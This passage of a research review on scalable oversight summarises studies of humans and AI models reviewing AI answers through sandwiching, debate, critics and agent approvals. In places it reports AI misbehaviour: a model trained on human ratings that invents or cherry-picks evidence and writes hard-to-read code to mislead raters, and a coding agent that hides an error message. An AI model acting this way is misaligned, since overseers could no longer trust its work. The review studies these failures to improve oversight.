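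### Working with an unreliable assistant

When the producer is an AI model, the reviewer can question it. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this, called *sandwiching*. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end.

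Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an answer key instead of experts. Five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another five answered questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat freely with a language model, and later answered new questions alone.

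| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The people with the model did better than both the people alone and the model alone. According to their notes, on the exam questions they asked the model for individual facts before asking for an answer. This is a defence against anchoring, and one participant said it prevented "priming" by false answers. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it, which they could do without having read the story.

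Participants also trusted the model too much. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues describe a participant who accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they had no way to check it.

The table leaves out two of the ten participants, one in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% on their own. Excluding them was reasonable because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it means the results describe people whom the model was likely to help. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a model on an unsolved problem could do. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

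### Judging a debate

Two years later, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about the same collection of stories, but the judges couldn't see the story at all. Two copies of a language model that could see it argued for opposing answers, supporting their claims with quotations that a program checked against the text. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Khan and colleagues also tested AI models as judges, but those tests belong with the experiments on critics.

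Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In Khan and colleagues' version, the experimenters assigned the consultant an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants and became less accurate as a result, while more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

Debate did better than consultancy in this setting, but the comparison was weak because the consultant was wrong half the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%. Real models are right far more often than that, so always agreeing with them is a much stronger strategy, and a reviewer is only useful if they are more accurate than that.

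### When deferring to the model looks like oversight

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked whether the people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had evaluated the model's arguments. They obtained the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, people whose final answer was right had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest when people hadn't consulted the model at all.

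They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. An invented example shows how much this strategy could raise scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. A model scores 60%, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person copies the model only on the questions they don't know, the pair scores 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%. That is close to what Bowman and colleagues measured, even though the person in the example never catches a flaw in anything the model wrote.

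The pair's gain over the model comes entirely from knowledge the person had and the model lacked, so it shrinks as models learn more and disappears once a model knows everything the person knows. Models have since reached the estimated expert score on these exam questions.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this rule. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The rule also doesn't explain the results on the story questions, where nobody knew the answers beforehand and conversation length had no clear relationship to accuracy. People had the text and could check the model against it, so the story half of the 2022 experiment still looks like evidence of real reviewing.

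Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on topics that participants would know little about: surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an artificial language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

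Half of these participants had also read the model's argument for each of the two options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), also looks at the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer despite the model's initial error. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the correct answer and argued for it.

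### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, and revised their estimates. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 36 of the 48. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave their final estimates. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

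The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74%, no better than the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. On average, both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value.

The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and counted that as support. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A layperson who finds no objection after 20 minutes of reading about the law of evidence has learnt very little, because they might well have found none even if the model was wrong. The guidance didn't help much. On the items the model had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead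 a non-expert towards the right answer.

Some participants earned a $15 bonus for each of 45 questions they answered correctly, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, though individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that working without an AI answer is better, and its members were not randomly assigned.

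Even with equal accuracy, a person's answer is a more useful check on a model's answer if they reached it alone. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On two-option questions they would agree about 62% of the time, and 89% of the answers they agreed on would be right. An organisation could accept those answers and send the rest to an expert. Real errors would overlap more, because some questions are hard for everyone. If the person sees the model's answer first and is swayed by it, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

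Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help, on two-option questions, and write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They didn't test a debate with several rounds, and expert judges might resist the model's influence better. However, they know of no published experiment in which human judges using such a method did better than people who simply read a leading model's preferred answer and its reasons.

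### Models trained to win approval

The models in these experiments were not trying to get wrong answers past the participants. But developers commonly train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards whatever the raters approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how this affects raters by having people judge answers a model gave before and after this training. The answers were to questions about stories and programming problems, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each one.

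The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and by 18 on the programming problems. In this report's terms, the reviewers' recall fell by the same amounts, although the reviewers had not become worse. On the stories, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence and made more consistent arguments for false answers. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the simple tests people tried even when it was wrong.

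In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, the technique that worked best was getting GPT-3.5 to contradict itself. That technique doesn't work on a model that argues consistently for a false answer. The time limits in Wen and colleagues' study probably made the reviewers' job harder, but people who approve an AI system's work during a busy day often have less than three minutes.

### Approving what an AI agent does

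Users of AI agents now make such decisions often. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs most commands or changes a file. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests, and warned that people who are asked so often stop paying close attention.

That may be true, but the approval rate can't show it. If 70 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves the other 930, or 93%. If 100 are harmful, a careless reviewer who refuses 25 of them and 45 of the 900 harmless ones also approves 930, including 75 harmful ones. The first reviewer's recall is 100%, while the second's is 25%.

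Most requests are probably harmless. For example, an agent that has just edited a program will ask to run the program's tests, and the user who asked for the edit has good reason to agree. If only 1 request in 100 were harmful, a careful reviewer would approve about 99% of them, and an approval rate of 93% would mean that people were refusing too many requests. People also refuse safe requests because they want the work done differently.

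Users can also keep watch without approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, or it could let more harmful actions through before anyone notices. To find out, a company would have to plant requests it knows are harmful, in a setting where they can do no damage, and count how many its users stop.

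## Experiments in which one AI model reviews another and the answer is revised

A language model can review thousands of answers in a day, so researchers can test AI reviewers on far more questions than they could with human reviewers. In the usual procedure, one model, the producer, answers a question. A second model reads the question and the whole answer and is told that the answer may be right or wrong. It keeps the answer or writes a corrected one, and a program compares the result with an answer key. In some experiments, the reviewer only writes an objection, and the producer revises its own answer.

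Researchers often report how much more accurate the final answers are than the producer's first answers. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) shows how this comparison can mislead. In its experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B reviewed mathematics answers by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was right 41% of the time on its own and 74% after the review, a gain of 33 points. But Qwen was right 81% of the time when it answered alone, so using only Qwen would have been more accurate than having it review Llama's answers.

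Zhang and Shrestha call this kind of gain *capability transfer*, in which a stronger reviewer supplies answers it could have given by itself. They reserve the word *verification* for cases where the revised answers are more accurate than either model's answers alone. When the reviewer is the weaker model, the revised answers only have to be more accurate than the producer's original ones.

### Nine of 96 reviews beat the stronger model

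Zhang and Shrestha used 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They formed 48 pairs, 12 each for mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. The models in a pair differed in capability by 0.5 to 40 points. In each pair, the stronger model reviewed the weaker one's answers and vice versa, on 832 to 2,500 questions per subject.

| Result of the review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
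|---|---|---|
| Worse than the producer alone | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the producer | 5 | 18 |
| Better than the producer, worse than the stronger model | 22 | – |
| Better than the producer, level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
| Better than the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

Stronger reviewers raised the producer's accuracy by 7.6 points on average, but the revised answers still scored 3.1 points below what the reviewers achieved alone. Weaker reviewers lowered the producer's accuracy by 1.6 points. All nine successes were in mathematics and general knowledge. In programming, no weaker reviewer improved on the producer, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 42% to 30%.

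Weaker reviewers did clear damage more often when the capability gap was larger. They did so in 10 of the 13 pairs that were at least 14 points apart, compared with 12 of the 35 closer pairs. They were no more likely to turn a given right answer into a wrong one in the far-apart pairs, but those pairs had about twice as many questions that only the producer could answer, so the same error rate ruined more right answers.

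A small gap in ability did not guarantee success either. Among the 26 pairs less than 8 points apart, seven weaker reviewers improved the results and seven made them worse. Both groups adopted the reviewer's own right answers only about a quarter of the time. But on questions that only the producer had answered correctly, the successful reviews preserved 92% of the right answers and the harmful ones 72%. The weaker reviewers that helped in this experiment differed mainly in leaving correct work alone, which fits the earlier calculation of repairs minus damage.

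### How a reviewer loses an answer it already had

On average, the weaker model in each pair was right and the stronger one wrong on 7.5% of the questions, so always picking the right answer when only one model had it would have added 7.5 points to the stronger model's score. Reviews lost most of this potential gain because the reviewers anchored on the producer's answer. Zhang and Shrestha looked at questions that the reviewer had answered correctly alone and the producer had got wrong. After reading the wrong answer, stronger reviewers gave the right one only 40% of the time, and weaker reviewers 17%. When reviewers no longer gave the right answer, they gave the producer's wrong answer more than half the time.

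One of the questions is how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Such a number must be the square of a prime. For example, 9 is divisible only by 1, 3 and 9. The answer is therefore the number of primes whose squares are below 1,000. The largest is 31, because its square is 961 and the square of the next prime, 37, is 1,369. The primes up to 31 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31, so the answer is 11.

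Llama-3.1-8B counted the primes "less than 31", which leaves out 31 itself, and answered 10. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it correctly wrote that the limit was less than *or equal to* 31, but its list of primes stopped at 29, as Llama's had, and it answered 10.

To test whether any second pass would make reviewers abandon some right answers, Zhang and Shrestha repeated the reviews on part of the questions but showed each reviewer its own earlier answer instead of the producer's. The reviewers kept 467 of 468 such right answers in mathematics and 449 of 493 in general knowledge, compared with 306 and 218 when they saw the producer's answer.

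The original instructions had also told reviewers to retain a correct solution, which might have encouraged them to defer. In four of the pairings, Zhang and Shrestha replaced these instructions with a request to solve the question first, commit to an answer, and only then consult the other solution. This didn't help. Reviewers kept 55% of their right answers, compared with 61% under the old wording. When they committed to a right answer, they stood by it in 143 of 144 cases, but many of the answers they committed to were already the producer's. A model can use everything in its input from the first word it writes, so a researcher who wants an independent answer has to ask for it separately, without the other answer in the input.

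### Choosing between two answers

Producing two separate answers takes no more computation than producing one and reviewing it, so Zhang and Shrestha also tried choosing between two answers. Their *selector* is a small statistical program that estimates which answer is more likely to be right, using measurements such as the answers' lengths, whether they agree, and the probability each model assigned to the words it wrote. It was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model, and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one. Using the selector took 1.9 times as much computation as the stronger model alone, while review took 2.6 to 2.8 times as much, partly because the reviewer has to read the producer's whole answer.

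This comparison favours the selector somewhat, because Zhang and Shrestha trained it separately for each pair on questions with known answers (1,000 in mathematics and in general knowledge). A simpler rule that needs no training, picking the answer whose words had the higher average probability, did 3.7 points worse than the stronger model alone. They reply that people need questions with known answers anyway, to find out which model is stronger. That is fair for two close models, but a few dozen questions would be enough to rank two models 30 points apart. Keeping the answers independent preserved the possible gain, but achieving it still required a good way to choose between them. JEV, a commercial AI judge that read both answers, achieved more of the gain and beat the stronger model by 4.1 points.

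### When the producer decides what to change

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), the model that produced a solution also revised it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers read the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself; gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI; and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected each solution and explained why. After a rejection, Gemini read the objection and revised its solution once.

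| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% (41 of 48) | 56% (27 of 48) | 4% (2 of 48) |
| False-rejection rate | 35% (18 of 52) | 2% (1 of 52) | 0% (0 of 52) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers changed to other wrong answers | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected answers left unchanged | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Final score out of 100 | 58 | 64 | 52 |

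Self-review had the highest recall because it objected to so many solutions, including more than a third of the correct ones. Only 9 of the 41 wrong answers that Gemini rejected became right after revision. Its reviews also made three right answers wrong, leaving a net gain of 6 points, which could easily be chance. The gpt-oss-20b reviewer caught fewer errors but made only one mistaken objection. Its gain of 12 points is statistically significant, but the difference between the two reviewers' final scores is not.

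Revisions often failed to fix errors in other experiments too. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested four families of models and found that between 53% and 94% of revisions were still wrong after a model flagged an error. In Tanveer's experiment, 78% of the wrong answers flagged by self-review were still wrong after revision, compared with 56% of those flagged by gpt-oss-20b.

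The Llama reviewer changed no answers because it accepted 98 of the 100 solutions, and the producer kept its answers to the other two problems. The reviews mostly restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct. On one problem, the reviewer endorsed an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133. The reviews still doubled the amount of text the models had to process. With a longer prompt, the same model returned mostly empty text, so better instructions might have produced useful reviews.

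When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it wrongly rejected 18 right ones. It then returned the same answer in 15 of those cases despite the objection, and changed to a wrong answer in the other three. In one of the three, the objection misapplied a fact about circles and triangles, and Gemini changed a correct 17 to 7. If it had changed to a wrong answer all 18 times, the final score would have been 43, well below the initial 52. Counting only the three spoiled answers would therefore understate how poor the reviewer was.

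Tanveer calls this "revision inertia", but when self-review rejected an answer, the producer changed 32 of 41 wrong answers (78%) and only 3 of 18 right ones (17%). The producer may be able to tell valid objections from mistaken ones, but the same difference could arise even if it ignored the objections. A model that solves a problem twice will probably reach the same answer again if its method was sound.

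Ignoring good objections leads to worse answers. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared two ways of organising several models to solve mathematics problems. In one, a dedicated reviewer sent its criticism as advice, and 86% of its warnings pointed to a real error. In the other, the models discussed a shared answer, and only 64% of the warnings were right. The second arrangement still produced better answers because correct criticism was more likely to change them.

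Tanveer describes the experiment as a pilot. It used one producer, one set of instructions and one round of revision, and all the problems had numerical answers. Tanveer doesn't report how many problems gpt-oss-20b can solve alone. If it can solve more than 64, the 12-point gain is capability transfer, and giving it the problems directly would have been better. The experiment also had only three reviewers, each from a different company, so it can't show whether general ability or some other difference between the models explains the results.

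### Self-review and review by another model

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another model, using two much larger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 competition problems and reviewed both its own programs and the other's. The reviewer could read each program but not run it, and then wrote the final version.

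| Writer and reviewer | Writer alone | After review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by itself | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude, reviewed by itself | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

No combination beat Claude alone, as we would expect from Zhang and Shrestha's results. Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing itself, even though it had no help from a stronger model. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had checked its work less the first time. It spent about 38 seconds on each problem, while Claude spent 86. A second pass might then make up for effort missing from the first, and a model that had already made that effort would gain little.

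They also read some of the programs that got worse. In one, GPT-5.5 had replaced Claude's working method with an entirely different one that failed. The instructions required every reviewer to return a finished program, even if nothing was wrong. Asking reviewers first whether the program needed any change might have prevented some of this damage.

Using a different model as the reviewer may matter less than using a good one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scored code reviews on a measure that combines recall with the share of objections that are valid. The better of two outside models scored 32.3%, and the model that produced the code, reviewing it in a fresh conversation, scored 28.6%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The gap between the two outside models was larger, at 8.3 points, but it could also be due to chance.

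Two models that answer questions equally well can differ as reviewers. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Each reviewed the answers of a third model, which had got 786 right. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 wrong answers but made 122 right ones wrong, lowering the score to 762. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and made 66 wrong, raising the score to 813.

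### Weak critics that seem to help

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, report better results for weak reviewers. They argue that a weak model that can't solve or judge a hard problem may still make a useful suggestion, for instance that a condition is missing. The strong model answers, the weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it. They used Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, with a smaller version as its critic. In the mathematics test, they used Qwen3-8B with a critic that scored only 40% on its own.

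| Test, scored on one attempt | Strong model alone | After a weak model's critique |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The mathematics gain is two problems out of 60, and the science gain is about three questions out of 198. The gain in following instructions is large, but it may come more from the second attempt than from the critic. Jin and colleagues didn't test having the strong model revise without a critique.

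One test used bad critiques, where possible ones that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. The strong model had up to 16 attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On instruction-following tasks, it solved 78% alone, 91% with the weak critic and 88% with the worst critiques. The gain from the worst critiques was therefore about four-fifths of the gain from the weak critic.

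Critique quality made more difference on the science questions, where the strong model scored 84% alone, 90% with the weak critic and 83% with the worst critiques. But these questions are multiple choice with four options, and 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time, so a critic could raise this score just by making the model switch answers more often.

Jin and colleagues then trained two strong models to answer as they would after a good critique, without needing to see one. Phi-4's average score on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The other model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, was tested on a different set of science questions. Its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. For the training examples, they kept only critiques that led to a correct answer. This requires an answer key or some other way to recognise correct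 work, which a weak supervisor lacks on problems too hard for it to judge.

### A critic for long programming tasks

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a system that reviews an AI coding agent's work while it is still going on. An agent may spend dozens of turns searching files, editing code and running tests. A critic model reads the record every few turns, and whenever the agent keeps repeating an action, runs into errors, makes no progress or says it has finished. Usually the critic lets the agent continue. Otherwise it proposes a note that describes one problem, the evidence for it, a correction, and a test of whether the problem is solved. A separate call to the same model then audits the note and can reject it. If the note passes, it remains visible to the agent until a later audit finds that the agent has met the test.

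In one case, an agent ran eight searches in a row that returned nothing because its search tool didn't support one of the options it was using. The agent had hidden the error message showing this. The critic pointed out the problem and suggested another command, which found the right file at once. After two further corrections, the agent completed the task, which it had failed in all three runs without the critic. The flaw in the search was obvious, even though the program was hard to repair.

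With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B improved from 65.9% to 73.8% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 32.4% to 41.3% on DeepSWE, a harder set of software projects. It gained 4 points on a third set. Mei and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.6 Sol does these tasks by itself, so some or all of the improvement could be capability transfer from the critic.

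Mei and colleagues' tests of self-review are more informative on this point. On DeepSWE, both Qwen3.8-27B and another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained 6.2 points when they served as their own critics. Because each model reviewed its own work, the gains couldn't have come from a stronger reviewer. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the gains might still reflect extra computation, because they didn't give the unreviewed agents the same amount.

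Auditing the critic's notes raised the gain from 2.6 points to 7.9 on Terminal-Bench and from 4.5 to 8.9 on DeepSWE. More capable producers tended to act on the notes more readily, so the critic rescued more of their failures but also disrupted more tasks they would have completed without it. Feedback didn't help the small Qwen3.5-9B, which was unable to carry it out and solved no DeepSWE task with or without a critic.

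### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Zhang and Shrestha test whether two models together beat the better one alone. *Opera*'s main results omit the critic's score when it works alone, and Jin and colleagues don't compare review with a plain second attempt. Adding those comparisons might shrink the positive results considerably. The self-review gains on DeepSWE would be the hardest to explain away, because they at least can't come from a stronger model's help.

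Who decides the final answer probably matters too. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiment, a weak reviewer wrote the final answer, so its own mistakes could replace correct work. In the experiments by Tanveer, by Jin and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues, the reviewer could only object, and the producer could ignore the objections. None of these studies tested both arrangements on the same questions with the same models, so this explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

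The tasks also differ in what information they give reviewers. To check the answer to an examination question, a reviewer usually has to solve the question again, which a weak reviewer can't do. A coding agent's record contains error messages and test results, which a reviewer can use without being able to write the program. Instruction-following tasks similarly contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a reviewer can check one at a time. A weaker reviewer has the best chance of helping when the flaws are obvious and the producer overlooked evidence it had.

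### From small models to leading ones

The 40% and 17% in Zhang and Shrestha's anchoring result come from small models that mostly answered without extended reasoning, so they are poor estimates for current leading models. They also reran Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, using 500 mathematics questions. When it reviewed the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93% of the right answers that only it had, up from 77% without reasoning mode. When it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B, it still lost 21 of the 64 right answers that only it had, and in 14 of those cases it switched to the other model's answer. In both cases it scored about 3 points lower than it did alone.

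The broader finding, that a review often falls short of the better model, has more support. Xiang and colleagues also found this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though they tested only that pair and one kind of task.

Newer models can also be poor at judging whether an answer is wrong, which is the step before revising it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, review 2,180 pieces of AI-written code, half of them wrong. Seven of the models were lenient and rejected only 5% to 23% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. For every model, the share of wrong code it rejected was at most 15 percentage points higher than the share of correct code it rejected. The experiment gave the reviewers limited information, and a reviewer that could run the code might do much better.

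Researchers will also need harder questions to measure how much review improves the answers of leading models. When Zhang and Shrestha switched on reasoning for both the producer and the reviewer, the three Qwen3 models they tested each got 96% to 98% of the mathematics questions right without review, so a reviewer had very few errors to correct.

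## Experiments in which a critic advises a weaker judge

A review can also end in a verdict instead of a revision. The producer answers, a critic states any objections to the answer, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the answer is right. Because the answer isn't revised, a poor review can't make a good answer worse, though it can get it rejected. Developers want these verdicts partly for training models.

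The critic is supposed to make the judge's task smaller, as in Leike's example of software bugs. If the critic writes that a program fails when *n* is 3 and *s* is 3, the judge can *test* the objection by working through that one input. The judge can also take the objection on trust, but a judge who always does so is right exactly as often as the critic.

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code to human judges. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges that year, asking them about stories they couldn't see. Reading debates about the stories raised the judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak models as judges of stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text hidden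 from the judge, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of contest between a supervisor and a stronger model. Debate gave the supervisor the best chance at a given gap in ability, but in all four the supervisor did worse as the other model grew stronger.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps and when it doesn't. The judges could see the whole problem and the whole answer. Two copies of a stronger model played the producer and the critic. The critic read the answer and said whether it agreed, each side then made two speeches, and the judge gave a verdict.

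They compared this with consultancy, where the producer defends its answer without a critic. This comparison is fairer than the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment, because the producer always defended an answer it had chosen.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must produce the next grid exactly.

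Most answers were right, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1, which averages one score for wrong answers and one for right answers. The score for wrong answers is

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + right answers wrongly flagged)

and the score for right answers swaps the roles. If 26% of the answers are wrong, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but gets a macro-F1 of only 43%. The recall figures below are approximate and follow from the paper's error counts.

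| Producer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain from debate | Recall with consultancy | Recall with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 51% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 30% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 points | 58% | 58% |
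| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 62% | 57% |

Debate helped the first three judges mainly by getting them to reject more wrong answers, and their false-rejection rates stayed below 5%. The last two differences could easily be due to chance.

Part of the gain comes from how badly the judges did under consultancy. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it caught about 59% of wrong answers but also rejected a third of the right ones. Hearing the producer's defence made it accept more answers of both kinds, so it rejected only 4% of the right ones but caught only 30% of the wrong ones. Compared with showing it the answer alone, adding the critic helped Opus 4.5 mostly by endorsing right answers.

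The size of the gain is uncertain. With only 120 puzzles, the true gain for the Gemini pair could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 23 points. For the larger Qwen pair, giving the judge simpler instructions halved the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the better estimate. The original instructions had told the judge to distrust the producer's defence and look for a failing input. When there was no critic, these instructions lowered the judge's score, apparently because they led it to invent bugs. In one case, the judge rejected a correct program because it claimed the program overwrote the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented this.

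### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must test what the critic says. The next table shows plain accuracy, calculated from the same error counts. Its last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

| Judge | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge after critic's first message | Own checking, without critic | Own checking, with critic |
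|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 91% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83% | 80% | 82% | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 77% | 61% | 25% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge. In the other two, the critic had almost nothing to add. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so this difference, a common argument for debate, can't explain why only three gained.

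When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was already acting as critic, the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3. It shrank because the stronger judge needed less help, not because debate got worse.

All five judges ended up about as accurate as their critics, so anyone who wanted only the most accurate verdict could have used the critic's and left out the judge. Similarly, using the stronger model alone often worked better than having it review a weaker one. A separate judge is worth having if the critic can't be trusted, for example because it might overlook mistakes made by a copy of itself. These experiments didn't test that, since the critics were free to say what they believed and nobody had trained them to deceive.

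### Testing an objection or taking it on trust

The two judges that gained nothing did much less checking when a critic was present. They tended to summarise what the participants had said and pick a side. This made little difference to gpt-oss-20b's accuracy, because the judgment it adopted was about as good as its own. Doing the same with a worse critic would have made it less accurate.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so these five pairs can't show what happens when only one condition fails. A judge that tests every objection might gain something even from a critic no better than itself, if the two make different mistakes.

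Elasky and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cases, though the transcripts they print don't quite match their account of either.

The successful case is a program for a problem called *Construct a tree*. Given two numbers, *n* and *s*, the program has to arrange *n* points in a tree so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*, or print "No" if that is impossible. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. The smallest total comes from a star, where every other point hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have size 1, so the total is 2*n* − 1. But the producer's program rejects only totals that are below *n* or too large. Given *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it prints "Yes" and builds a star, whose total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

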